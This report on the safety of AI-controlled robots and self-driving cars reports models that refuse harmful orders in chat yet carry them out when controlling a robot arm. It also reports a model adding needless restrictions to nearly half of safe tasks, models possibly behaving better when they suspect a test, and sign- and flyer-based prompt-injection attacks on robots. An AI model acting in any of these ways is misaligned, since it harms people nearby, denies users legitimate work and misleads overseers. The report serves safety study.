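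The team had to search for the right appearance for a sign as well as the right words. The driving system correctly stopped for pedestrians despite one sign that told it to go on. The attacker also has to know the robot's standing instructions and be able to test signs on the same model beforehand. Such testing may be fairly easy to arrange, because many robots use widely available models.

At a security conference in Taiwan in 2026, researchers from VicOne held a flyer in front of a robot dog, and it threw a punch instead of making a heart shape with its front legs (iThome, *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*). VicOne sells robot security and had trained the dog's model itself, so the demonstration illustrates the attack well but is weak evidence about robots on the market.

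A delivery robot ought to obey a sign that closes a pavement, so designers shouldn't make robots ignore all writing. They have to get the model to treat a sign as information about the place, and to take orders only from its user. They can instruct it to do so, but the same model processes both the sign's text and the user's orders, and nothing in its structure separates them.

### When nobody is attacking

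The latest tests suggest that a robot may do harm about as often without an attacker as with one. Chang and colleagues built 91 simulated household scenes, each with an order that would cause harm if carried out, such as closing a microwave while a cat is in the way of the door. They gave twelve language models control of a robot arm through simple commands, one of which was to refuse. Separately, they showed each model the same scenes and orders and asked whether carrying out each order would be risky. The table shows results for nine of the twelve models.

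| Model | Judged the order risky when asked | Refused it when in control | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88% | 72% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93% | 72% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 59% | 31% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 57% | 39% |
| Grok 4.7 | 93% | 25% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78% | 11% | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 96% | 13% | 63% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 7% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 91% | 8% | 70% |

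In the remaining runs, the model did not refuse because of the danger, but it also caused no harm, usually because it failed at the task. Nothing in the simulator can burn, so a run counted as harmful if the simulated objects reached a dangerous arrangement, such as a tissue box on a lit burner.

GPT-6 Luna identified the danger in nearly every scene when Chang and colleagues asked about it, but still carried out the order in most of them when it controlled the robot arm. The twelve models did worst when the order sounded ordinary and only the picture showed the danger. They caused harm in 50 per cent of runs in those scenes, compared with 25 per cent where the original wording of the order revealed the danger.

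Orders that involved poisoning, such as putting a closed medicine bottle within a baby's reach, were among the hardest cases. They led to harm in 61 per cent of runs and to refusal in only 7 per cent. Claude Fable 5.2 put medicine next to a baby while, in its own words, "staying clear of the baby". It was guarding against a collision, when the danger was poisoning.

The team also disguised the orders by replacing the names of objects with vague descriptions and adding innocent reasons. The rate of harm hardly changed, from 37.5 per cent with the plain orders to 36.7 per cent with both disguises. This is a strong reason to treat malice and error separately. If the danger comes from the robot's surroundings, an attacker doesn't need to disguise the order, and an owner who means no harm can cause the same accident.

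In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap from a smaller test that used both a simulated and a real robot. They gave seven models five dangerous tasks, such as heating a can of compressed air. The models refused 73 per cent of the time when a user asked for step-by-step instructions in text, but 19 per cent of the time when they controlled a simulated two-armed robot using images from its cameras. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused every request in text and none on the real robot. Naming the objects for the models made no difference in simulation, so failure to recognise them cannot be the whole explanation.

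The two teams disagree about how much of the harm comes from misreading the scene. Sun and colleagues found that misreading was the most common pattern on the real robot, where one model mistook a doll for a bag. Chang and colleagues attributed only 9 per cent of harmful runs to it. In 49 per cent, the model's notes included neither the victim nor the hazard. In 26 per cent, the notes included them but did not identify a danger, and in 16 per cent the model identified a danger and went ahead. The teams may partly be labelling the same failures differently, because a model that leaves a cat out of its notes may have overlooked it or may have had no reason to write about it. Misreading could also be more common with real cameras and clutter than in a clean simulation.

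Both teams found that models check for danger at the start, if they check at all. In the simulated scenes, 88 per cent of refusals came before the arm moved. On the real robot, only 12 of 214 refusals came partway through, and in 11 of those the clue to the danger had been visible in the first picture. Reminding the models that the people and animals were living beings raised refusals from 27 to 37 per cent. The reminder is easy to add, but the models still did not refuse in most cases.

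Refusing is often the wrong response. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) let models choose between going ahead, going ahead with precautions, refusing, asking a question, recovering from a mistake and calling a person. A model scored only if it chose correctly, identified the risk and proposed a workable next step. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 56 per cent on single pictures and 62 per cent on sequences. It never agreed to a forbidden task, but it put needless restrictions on nearly half of the safe ones.

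This result differs from those of the other two tests, in which models were far too willing. The likely reason is that Cui and colleagues asked the models to make a safety decision, much as Chang and colleagues did when they asked about risk. Current models are rather cautious when asked directly about safety, but much less so when it is only a side issue in a task about moving objects.

The eight vision-language-action models that Chang and colleagues tested caused harm in only 1 to 35 per cent of runs, mostly because they failed at their tasks. When the researchers trained π0.5 on harmless demonstrations of similar tasks, it became more capable and its harm rate rose from 19 to 35 per cent. Karne and Balaji tested another model that seemed to decline every harmful order, but it could not handle any order with a reason attached. A low harm rate in a clumsy robot is therefore no evidence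 of how a skilled one will behave. Clumsiness can also be dangerous. *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (2024) describes robots that knocked objects off a table after neutral instructions.

### Checking the plan against the room

A planner's output can go through a separate check before the robot moves. RoboGuard, the best known of these checks, comes from Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*. Its designer first writes general rules, such as "do not harm people". While the robot works, it keeps a map of the places and objects around it. A second language model, which never receives the user's words and so is hard to jailbreak, applies the rules to the map and writes specific prohibitions in formal logic. For the room with the toddler it might write

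G ¬ place(tablets, coffee table)

where G means "at every moment" and ¬ means "not". An ordinary program then goes through the plan step by step and rejects it if it breaks any prohibition. That last stage is mathematically certain to work, but the certainty covers only the prohibitions that the second model wrote. If the child is missing from the map, or if the model does not connect tablets with toddlers, the plan goes through with a formal proof that it is safe.

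In the designers' own tests on a small wheeled robot, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92.3 per cent to under 2.5 per cent. In tests by Yeke and colleagues, it accepted every harmless instruction, but it reduced RoboPAIR's average success only from 57 to 36 per cent and did nothing against the strongest attack. When RoboGuard translated instructions into robot commands, it sometimes dropped words such as "boiling" or "violently", so the commands no longer showed the danger. The comparison is not entirely fair, because RoboGuard needs a map and a set of rules, which Yeke's team had to supply as best it could. But anyone who installs it in a new building will face the same difficulty.

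*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) comes from the same group as the work on hidden triggers. It uses a language model to judge the robot's plan one action at a time, with a list of the relevant objects and a record of what earlier steps did to them. For example, throwing away a cardboard box is harmless unless the robot put somebody's medicine in it five steps earlier. The judge works from the plan and the state of the room, so a trigger in the original instruction should not reach it.

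The team tested PROTEA on household plans, some of which contained harmful steps among harmless ones. *Precision* is the share of flagged plans that were harmful, and *recall* is the share of harmful plans that the judge flagged.

| Judge | Precision, whole plan at once | Recall, whole plan at once | Precision, step by step | Recall, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 94% | 81% | 92% |
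| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 86% | 75% | 86% |
| Grok-3-mini | 93% | 96% | 69% | 95% |

With the step-by-step method, these three models caught no more harmful plans and raised more false alarms, for instance when the robot merely walked towards a rubbish bin. The method did help weaker judges. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, caught only 51 per cent of harmful plans when it read each one whole, and substantially more when it went step by step. All the judges are at least a year old, so current models may do better.

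False alarms matter more in homes than in tests, because harmful plans are much rarer in homes. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is harmful, and a checker catches 95 per cent of the harmful plans and wrongly stops 4 per cent of the rest. Out of 10,000 plans, it will catch nine or ten harmful ones and stop about 400 harmless ones. An owner who has seen about 40 false alarms for every real one will probably approve the next flagged plan without reading it.

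*EMBGuard* (2026), a small specialised checker, still recognised only 62 per cent of the safe plans, though 92 per cent of the plans it passed as safe were safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger general model, recognised 43 per cent of the safe plans.

These safeguards can also miss changes that happen while the robot is carrying out its plan. PROTEA's record tracks the effects that a language model predicts the robot's own actions will have, so it would not include a toddler who wanders in partway through the task. RoboGuard can update its map as the robot moves, which is better, provided that it repeats the safety check. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) argues for several layers of safeguards that take context into account. This seems right given the error rates, although extra layers help less if they all use the same kind of language model and overlook the same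 things.

### From tabletop arms to heavy machines

Simulation has been a fairly good guide to whether a model will refuse. When six models steered the gripper of the two-armed robot, Sun and colleagues recorded refusals in 19 per cent of simulated trials and 18 per cent of 612 real ones. The rates differed more when three of the models controlled the joints directly, at 31 per cent in simulation and 41 per cent on the robot.

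Those experiments used only robot arms at a table. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds that safety tests for robots remain concentrated in household simulators. Experiments on cars mostly test only the decision a model makes about a picture or video. None of them seems to have put a language model in control of a machine heavy enough to kill someone by driving into them.

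The same errors should occur in warehouse vehicles, because they arise before any motor turns. There is no obvious reason to expect a model that overlooks a cat in front of a microwave to detect a worker behind a loaded mule. It is harder to predict how often the errors would cause harm. A warehouse vehicle usually has a short list of permitted commands, trained staff and a separate emergency brake, all of which make a bad plan less likely to cause harm. But a mistake with 1,200 J of energy behind it leaves less chance to try again than a mistake with a plastic arm.

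It is also unclear whether models would be more careful around real people. Models refused to stab a doll 69 times before the robot moved, and in 35 of those cases they refused because it might be a real infant. This suggests that they might be more careful around people. But a model that suspects a test may also behave better than it would in real use, and Sun and colleagues think this could have made their refusal rates too high.

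A language model's response time limits what it can sensibly control. A car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in the two seconds a model might take to answer. A designer could reasonably let such a model choose a lorry's destination or which pallet to fetch, and leave steering and braking to faster software that can override the model.

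## Why switching off is not always safe

Software that overrides a language model has to put the machine into some other state, and switching everything off is only sometimes a good choice, which is the difficulty behind premise 4. Holding down the power button on a malfunctioning laptop might lose its owner an hour's work, but cutting power to a malfunctioning drone 50 metres above a playground could drop it on children.

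A *safe state* is a condition in which a machine that has developed a fault no longer endangers anyone. The machine must be able to reach this state with the parts that still work, and stay in it until help arrives. Hovering is not a safe state for a drone, because the battery will run out. "Anyone" includes people who have nothing to do with the machine, such as a patient in an ambulance stuck behind a stopped self-driving car.

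Feng and colleagues treat recovering from a fault and withstanding one as separate parts of safety, because a robot usually can't undo a physical action. They suggest measuring recovery by causing faults on purpose and recording how often and how quickly the machine's fallback routine works.

### A safe state for each machine

| Machine | If the power goes off | Safer condition | What it needs to get there |
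|---|---|---|---|
| Drone in the air | It falls | On the ground, away from people | Motors, battery, a height reading and usually a position |
| Legged mule on a slope | Its legs fold and it may roll | Lying down on level ground | Working legs and a few seconds |
| Maintenance robot holding a load | It may drop the load | Load set down, arm folded | Power and a clear surface |
| Car in a live lane | It rolls on, then blocks the lane | Parked out of traffic | Steering, brakes, sensors, charge and a free space |

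Drones often lose their radio link while their motors still work, so designers have to plan for it. The drone usually waits a set time and then does what its owner chose before take-off. The options in the PX4 autopilot include hovering, flying home, landing on the spot and cutting the motors. A drone that flies home normally climbs first to clear trees and buildings, which is sensible over a farm but dangerous inside a warehouse or under the approach to a runway. Landing on the spot is safe over a field but not over a motorway.

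The time a drone waits before reacting to a lost signal is also a compromise. At 15 metres per second, a drone that waits three seconds flies another 45 metres before it reacts, but if it waits only half a second, brief interference will make it abandon many flights.

A drone also needs to know its position to fly home, and a jammer may block the satellite signal along with the radio link. Without a position, the drone can still keep level and descend slowly, but it drifts with the wind. Descending from 50 metres at 1.5 metres per second takes 33 seconds, and a 5-metre-per-second breeze could carry it about 170 metres in that time. If the motors fail, only a parachute is likely to help. An unloaded FlyCart descending by parachute at 6 metres per second would still land with about 1,200 J of kinetic energy, as much as the loaded mule has at walking pace.

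A legged robot stays upright only while its motors are working. According to Sabouri, four-legged robots correct their balance 100 to 1,000 times a second. The Legged Squad Support System weighed about 540 kg fully loaded. If its legs folded and its body dropped 0.8 metres, the fall would release about 4,200 J, and on a slope the robot might then roll onto a soldier behind it.

A communication delay can have the same result as a power cut. According to Sabouri's survey, a delay of 50 milliseconds, which would not noticeably affect a wheeled robot, can make a four-legged one miss the moment when a raised leg has to take its weight on a stair. Sabouri also accepts delays of 50 to 200 milliseconds for robots that people steer with handheld controllers. Both figures can hold if the robot balances itself on board and the operator only chooses where it goes, which is a good reason to design it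 that way. Like the survey's other timings, the 50 milliseconds is only a rough guide.

Wheeled machines are easier to switch off safely, except on a hill. Ignoring friction, a 600 kg mule without brakes on a 10 per cent slope would gain about 1 metre per second every second, and after five seconds it would exceed twice its normal speed. Engineers prevent this with brakes that a spring closes and electric power holds open, so the brakes engage if the power fails.

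Spring-closed brakes and grippers also stop a maintenance robot from dropping its load when the power fails. But if the arm has pinned a technician against a pipe, the brakes keep the technician trapped, so rescuers need a way to release them by hand. The safe position for a valve depends on the plant. In an emergency, a cooling-water valve should usually stay open and a fuel valve should close. A robot that loses power with the handle half turned leaves the valve partly open, and may also block people from turning the handle themselves.

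Sabouri rates recovery from failure as trivial for wheeled robots, complex for legged ones and impossible for drones. The drone rating is fair when the motors fail but too harsh when the radio link is lost. Premise 4 is strongest for machines that need power to stay upright or in the air. It is weak for a slow wheeled mule on a level floor, where switching off and braking is nearly always right. Some information systems can't be switched off safely either, as the London laboratory attack showed.

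### Stopping without falling over

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop. Category 0 cuts the power at once. Category 1 brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. Category 2 brings it to rest and leaves the power on, so the motors can hold their position. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because a motor with power can still move if its software goes wrong.

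This works well for a lathe, but a two-legged robot that has stopped walking still falls over when its power is cut. Category 1 suits it only if "coming to rest" includes sitting or lying down first. Boston Dynamics lets Spot's programmers either cut the power immediately or let the robot settle first. Settling protects a person standing next to the robot on a staircase, but someone whose fingers are caught in a leg joint needs the robot to stop moving immediately.

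In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began drafting ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether on legs or on wheels. ISO standards typically take around three years, so this one may not be published until 2028 or later. Until then, manufacturers have to justify their own approach in a risk assessment. Many keep people out of the area where the robot might fall, which is practical in a warehouse but not in a home.

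### How far a machine travels before it stops

Even when stopping is the right response, it takes distance. The stopping distance is

d = v t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay before braking starts and a the deceleration. The table compares a half-second delay with a two-second one. Two seconds is realistic for a stop that depends on a remote operator: a quarter of a second for the picture to arrive, one and a half for the person to react, and another quarter for the command to travel back. The mule brakes more gently than the car so as not to tip its load.

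| Machine | Delay | Distance during the delay | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 13.4 m/s, braking at 6 m/s² | 0.5 s | 6.7 m | 15 m | about 22 m |
| The same car | 2 s | 26.8 m | 15 m | about 42 m |
| Mule at 2 m/s, braking at 2 m/s² | 0.5 s | 1 m | 1 m | 2 m |
| The same mule | 2 s | 4 m | 1 m | 5 m |

Suppose a child is standing 22 metres ahead of the car. With the short delay, the car stops just in front of the child. With the long delay, it hits the child at its full 48 km/h, and better brakes would not help, because it would not start braking until 5 metres beyond the child. A remote operator can therefore usefully tell a car which way to go round an obstacle, but cannot do its emergency braking.

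Cutting the power to a self-driving car is not a substitute for braking. At 48 km/h on level ground, the car would roll for about 450 metres if only the tyres and the air slowed it, at perhaps 0.2 metres per second squared.

### The car that stopped and then moved

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, waited at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash that followed, using two investigations that Cruise commissioned. After the light turned green, a woman walked onto the crossing on the far side of the junction against the signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, but oncoming traffic stopped her in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at about 35 km/h, threw her in front of the Cruise car and drove off.

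The Cruise car hit her at about 30 km/h, and its front left wheel ran over her. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, then set off again a twentieth of a second later with her underneath.

The car was pulling over to reach a safe state. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision the software chose between pulling over and staying put, depending on factors such as where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software classed this impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over, dragging the woman about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. It stopped because her body made a wheel slip and the software detected a problem with the car's movement, without identifying the cause. Otherwise the car might have gone on for up to 30 metres.

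The manoeuvre served no purpose. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car had also mistaken its location and did not recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

Remote staff could not have prevented the dragging, because the car was already pulling over when they connected to it, within five seconds of the impact. The engineering firm that examined the crash identified no hardware or software failure. The software worked as designed but acted on a wrong assessment of the situation.

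The industry calls a safe state a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the standard definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. It doesn't require the risk to be as low as possible, and it doesn't cover the danger to a person under the wheels.

Pulling over is still the better choice after many collisions, since another vehicle may hit a car that stays in its lane. Let p be the probability that somebody is trapped under or against the car, H the harm of moving in that case, q the probability that another vehicle hits the car if it stays, and C the harm of that crash. Moving is better only if

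p H < q C

On a motorway at night, the risk of staying stopped can be large. Here the speed limit was 25 miles per hour (40 km/h), and the car had correctly identified a pedestrian in front of it but lost track of her 0.3 seconds before the impact. A person who disappears at the moment of a collision is probably under the car. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed a remote worker's permission to move again. Waiting for permission would have blocked a city street for a minute or two, a minor disruption.

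Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. With the new version, according to Cruise, the car would have stayed where it was.

The company's behaviour after the crash did it more damage than the crash itself. A report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, published by Cruise (2024), found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. Cruise played or tried to play the full video in those briefings, but bad internet connections probably spoiled it in three of them, and its staff did not point out the dragging to the regulators. A regulator who hears only about the first impact will blame the Nissan, and has no reason to ask whether other cars would also move off with someone underneath. Employees said they did discuss the dragging fully with the city's police, fire and transport agencies, and the law firm found no proof of an intention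 to mislead. California suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October.

### Hundreds of cars waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases a car also sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and waits for a reply.

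This worked for the first few hours. Waymo (2026) states in a filing to California's utilities commission that requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m. and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions, and Fortune (2025) describes others that stopped in the middle, forcing drivers to swerve round them. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m. According to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves.

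This kind of queue can grow suddenly. Suppose ten workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 20 a minute. They can more or less keep up with 19 requests a minute. At 30 a minute, the queue grows by ten cars every minute, so after ten minutes 100 cars are waiting and the last will wait five minutes. Stopped cars can also block each other. According to a post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, this happened with some robotaxis, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order.

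The size of the disruption depends on whether one counts cars or stops. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), in its account of a city hearing, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo reports 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, so the SFCTA's figure must refer to stops. In over 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, which fits the city's count of 63 cars that somebody had to collect. Waymo also says, reasonably, that ordinary traffic jams caused some of the stops.

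The average stop is a poor measure of the harm, though. SFCTA records that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Each car had stopped safely by its own standard, but nobody had checked whether several hundred such stops at once were safe for the city.

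Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. That should shorten the queue, but it also means the cars make more decisions without a human check. The school-bus case suggests that the check was never very reliable, so the change is probably worthwhile. Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that its new rules needed to address. Philip Koopman disagrees, and argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. That seems fair, since an earthquake would probably cut power and phone networks together, just when ambulances need the roads most.

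### Wuhan, and later stoppages

A more dangerous stoppage followed in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026, when over a hundred robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service froze at the same time. Gioino (2026) reports that some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and that passengers spent up to two hours inside the cars. GDN Online quotes a traffic officer who said that the doors could be opened but some passengers hesitated to step out into heavy traffic. Staying in a car stopped in a live lane was also dangerous for them, though less so than getting out.

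Police found no injuries and suspected a system failure, according to Caixin Global (2026), although Carscoops reports several collisions. Analysts quoted by TechNode (2026) suggest that a communication or software fault triggered each car's "safe stop", a routine that may not have been designed for a whole fleet stopping at once. Carscoops also cites an unnamed source who claims that Baidu's engineers stopped the cars remotely to collect data. This claim is unconfirmed, but if it is true, the fleet stopped because a remote stop command worked.

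Six weeks earlier, China had published draft rules for cars that drive themselves but can ask a human driver to take over. According to Caixin Global's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026), a car whose driver doesn't respond would have to move out of the way of traffic and stop. This is better than stopping immediately, but a car that can no longer steer itself couldn't do it. After the Wuhan incident, China suspended new robotaxi licences and ordered safety checks. It has since resumed issuing permits in some cities, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*.

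Waymo cars in San Francisco also ran out of charge and blocked traffic around the Fourth of July (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). A car that runs out of charge in a jam cannot reach the kerb, so planning for a safe state includes keeping enough energy to get there. In November, the company paused its service in the city after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

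The same month, Waymo recalled its software partly because the cars had trouble at junctions where a police officer or city worker directs traffic by hand (Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). Officers often direct traffic during power cuts, so a car that no longer waits for confirmation at unlit traffic lights may then have to interpret hand signals.

### Who should be able to stop a machine

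A stop button without a password protects anyone in danger, but it also lets pranksters halt the machine. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a needless stop does. If pranksters pressed the button on a hospital mule 100 times a year and each stop wasted two minutes, the hospital would lose a little over three hours a year, which is a trivial loss for a button that works whenever it is needed. For a drone, a single malicious press could kill someone. The risk from the Vision 60's exposed stop command was somewhere in between, since halting that robot is harmless on a flat floor but perhaps not on a staircase.

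Passwords can't prevent every unwanted stop, because a stranger can often trigger one without sending a command. Jamming the radio link triggers the machine's lost-link behaviour, which is what it is programmed to do when it loses contact, and a traffic cone can be used to halt a robotaxi. Designers should therefore choose a lost-link behaviour that they would be willing to let a stranger trigger. For a drone, landing slowly in a clear spot meets this standard fairly well, but cutting the motors does not. A machine can also let anyone trigger a gentle stop while reserving the power cut for trained staff or someone within arm's reach.

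Opinions differ more about remote shutdown of whole fleets. Supporters want to be able to stop a dangerous fault faster than anyone could reach each machine. In 2017 the European Parliament proposed that robot designers should build in "kill switches", and the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system can make it "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act's wording is better because it requires the designer to work out what that state is. City officials mostly want self-driving cars to leave instead. A California law, AB 1777, lets them mark an emergency area electronically, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave or avoid it.

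Remote shutdown is risky because anyone who steals or misuses the command can halt the fleet. Ruter worried about this with its Chinese buses, and a city with 10,000 robotaxis would have more reason to worry.

Much of the disagreement disappears if a remote command changes only where the machine is going. Commands such as "take no more passengers" and "park at the next free space" leave braking and steering to the vehicle's own software, which can detect a lorry behind. Waymo's shutdown in December 2025 used this kind of command, although it came nearly an hour after the queue had begun to build. Someone who stole access to such commands could still remove robotaxis from the streets, but could not make them all stop on a bridge.

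This arrangement relies on the car's software, which may have failed or be under an intruder's control. In that case, someone has to go to the car. During the power cut, emergency crews took over and moved at least two Waymo cars by hand. City officials told the hearing in March that crews should not have to leave an emergency to do this. Waymo agreed but would not say when it would have the capacity to respond faster.

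## Lasting changes to equipment: the case of maintenance robots

If a maintenance robot cuts the wrong cable, the cable stays cut after the robot is stopped, whereas a street blocked by a stalled robotaxi returns to normal once somebody moves the car. Premise 5 depends on this difference. An owner can restore a deleted file exactly from a copy, but nobody can restore a damaged cable, bolt or hand that way.

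Not every change a robot makes to equipment is lasting. People can replace most broken equipment and reopen a valve that a robot closed by mistake, though some injuries are permanent. The cost of fixing a mistake depends partly on when somebody notices it. Replacing a bolt is cheap while the machine is still in pieces, but replacing it later may mean shutting down a factory.

### Robots that look and robots that repair

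Some maintenance robots only inspect, while others change the equipment they visit.

| Equipment | Only inspects | Alters the equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Wind turbines | Camera drones; LEBO Robotics' tester for lightning protection | Aerones' robot for worn blade edges |
| Power lines | Hydro-Québec's LineRanger, which rolls along the cables | Hydro-Québec's LineScout, which can also tighten bolts and clamp broken strands |
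| Gas mains | Crawlers with cameras | CISBOT, which seals the joints of old cast-iron pipes from inside |
| Damaged reactors at Fukushima, Japan | Robots with cameras and radiation meters | A telescopic device that brought out 0.7 grams of melted fuel in November 2024 |

Some of the clearest figures on maintenance robots come from wind turbines. Rain and dust wear away the front edge of a turbine's blades, so the turbine produces less electricity. *Robots Take on Wind Turbine Blade Erosion* (ENGIE Resources, 2026) reports that crews have traditionally repaired this edge from ropes or large platforms, and that the energy company ENGIE is testing a robot from the Latvian firm Aerones. The robot's tasks include sanding and filling the edge and applying a protective coating. At Dainville in France, it repaired 12 turbines at an average of 1.31 blades a day, against a target of one (Aerones, *Case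 Study with Vestas and TotalEnergies*, 2026).

Aerones (2025) counted 357 such repairs in October 2025 and expected more than 1,500 for the year. The trade magazine PES reports that the company serviced 7,920 turbines that year. Even if every repaired blade had been on a different turbine, only about a fifth of those turbines would have had this repair. The rest had some other service, such as an inspection, so the number of turbines serviced is a poor measure of how often robots alter them.

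The repairs are also fairly shallow. According to another article in PES, which grades erosion from 1 to 5, a robot can restore the blade's shape and coating at grade 3, but grade 4 exposes the material underneath and grade 5 can require structural repair. People still do most structural repairs by hand, according to Tecnalia's *A robotic system revolutionises the repair of wind blades*.

LEBO Robotics uses one robot to test whether a blade can conduct lightning safely and another to repair damage (Government of Japan, 2025). This separation probably also helps security, because an intruder who takes over a robot with no sander can still crash it into the blade but can't grind the blade away.

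### A small motor and a steam pipe

Suppose that a robot in a hospital's boiler house tightens the eight bolts that hold two sections of steam pipe together. Tightening a bolt stretches it slightly, and the stretched bolt squeezes the joint shut. The tension in the bolt is roughly

F = T / (K d)

where T is the torque (the turning force of the wrench), d the bolt's diameter and K a number that depends mostly on friction. With a torque of 400 newton-metres, a 20-millimetre bolt and a typical K of 0.2, the tension is 100,000 newtons, about the weight of ten tonnes. A 100-watt motor can supply this torque through gears if it turns the nut only about twice a minute. The robot can therefore be quite weak and still apply an enormous force.

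Now suppose that someone has greased the threads and nobody has told the robot's programmer. K falls to 0.12, and the same torque produces a force of about 167,000 newtons. A common type of steel bolt of this size starts to stretch permanently at around 160,000. All eight bolts are too tight, even though the robot has recorded the specified 400 newton-metres for each.

The extra force also crushes the gasket, the ring that seals the joint. The joint passes its pressure test that afternoon because the bolts still hold it tightly. But the pipe expands and contracts as it heats and cools, and the crushed gasket can't spring back to fill the gap. Four months later the joint starts to leak. An engineer who inspects it may be badly burned, and the hospital has to shut off the steam that heats its wards and sterilises its surgical instruments. The hospital then has to cancel operations because of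 work done by a robot that was never near the patients and may by then be in use in another building.

The energy that burned the engineer came from the boiler. Maintenance robots often work on equipment that stores far more energy than the robots themselves carry, in pressure, electricity, raised weights or taut cables. A cubic metre of air at ten times atmospheric pressure can do about 1.4 million J of work as it expands, roughly six times the kinetic energy of the self-driving car at 48 km/h. Maintenance robots work on such equipment every day as part of their job, whereas the delivery robot in Tallinn got in the way of a bus by accident.

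If someone had mentioned the grease that same afternoon, the hospital would have needed only eight new bolts and a gasket. Loosening the nuts would not have been enough, because the metal would have stayed stretched.

People make similar mistakes. In June 1990 a windscreen blew out of a British Airways jet, and the captain hung halfway out of the gap until the plane landed. He survived. A maintenance manager had fitted the windscreen just over a day earlier, using 84 bolts that were slightly too narrow to hold it against the cabin pressure. The airline's procedures had not required a second person to check the job.

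### A propeller with a hidden flaw

Two experiments from about ten years ago tested whether an attacker could deliberately cause delayed damage of this kind. In the first, *dr0wned* (Belikovetsky, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2016), the researchers played both the attacker and the victim, a drone owner who prints his own spare propellers. They broke into the owner's computer with a deceptive email and replaced the propeller's design file with one that contained a small internal flaw.

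The researchers used trial and error to find a flaw that would let the propeller survive take-off and fail later. Holes drilled in a finished propeller hardly weakened it, while large internal gaps made it break within seconds. In the laboratory, a normal printed propeller ran at more than 15,000 revolutions per minute for over five minutes. A flawed one broke at 10,457 revolutions per minute after about ten seconds of rapid acceleration.

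They then flew the drone with three normal propellers and one flawed one. It flew for 1 minute 43 seconds before the flawed propeller broke on the fourth fast climb. The fall from a considerable height destroyed a motor and the camera. Nobody could have detected the flaw just by looking at the propeller.

The experiment illustrates premise 5. The owner could restore the original design file from a backup, but that would not fix any propeller he had already printed. He would have to work out when the file had changed and throw away everything he had printed since.

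The experiment is weaker evidence about industry, because it involved one flight and a hobbyist's printer, and the attackers could practise on the same models of printer and drone. Belikovetsky and colleagues argue that similar attacks could work on metal parts for safety-critical machines, but note that manufacturers usually test working parts with methods such as ultrasound, which can reveal internal gaps. Blowers and colleagues raised the same concern about sabotaged parts that nobody inspects or tests before use. The danger is probably greatest for cheap spare parts that go straight from the printer into a machine.

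### An arm that was two millimetres off

*An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, 2017) describes how the team took over the computer that controls an ABB factory arm. The arm corrects its position much as the hovering drone does. The team halved the constant k for one joint, so the arm reacted less strongly to its own errors. When they told it to move in a straight line, it strayed by less than 2 millimetres.

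That may be enough to ruin a part, depending on the job. The arm was not making anything during the test, so the team only inferred that products would be defective. They also prepared settings meant to drive the joints past their physical limits. They couldn't risk breaking the arm, so they showed the settings to a technician, who agreed that the settings would wreck it.

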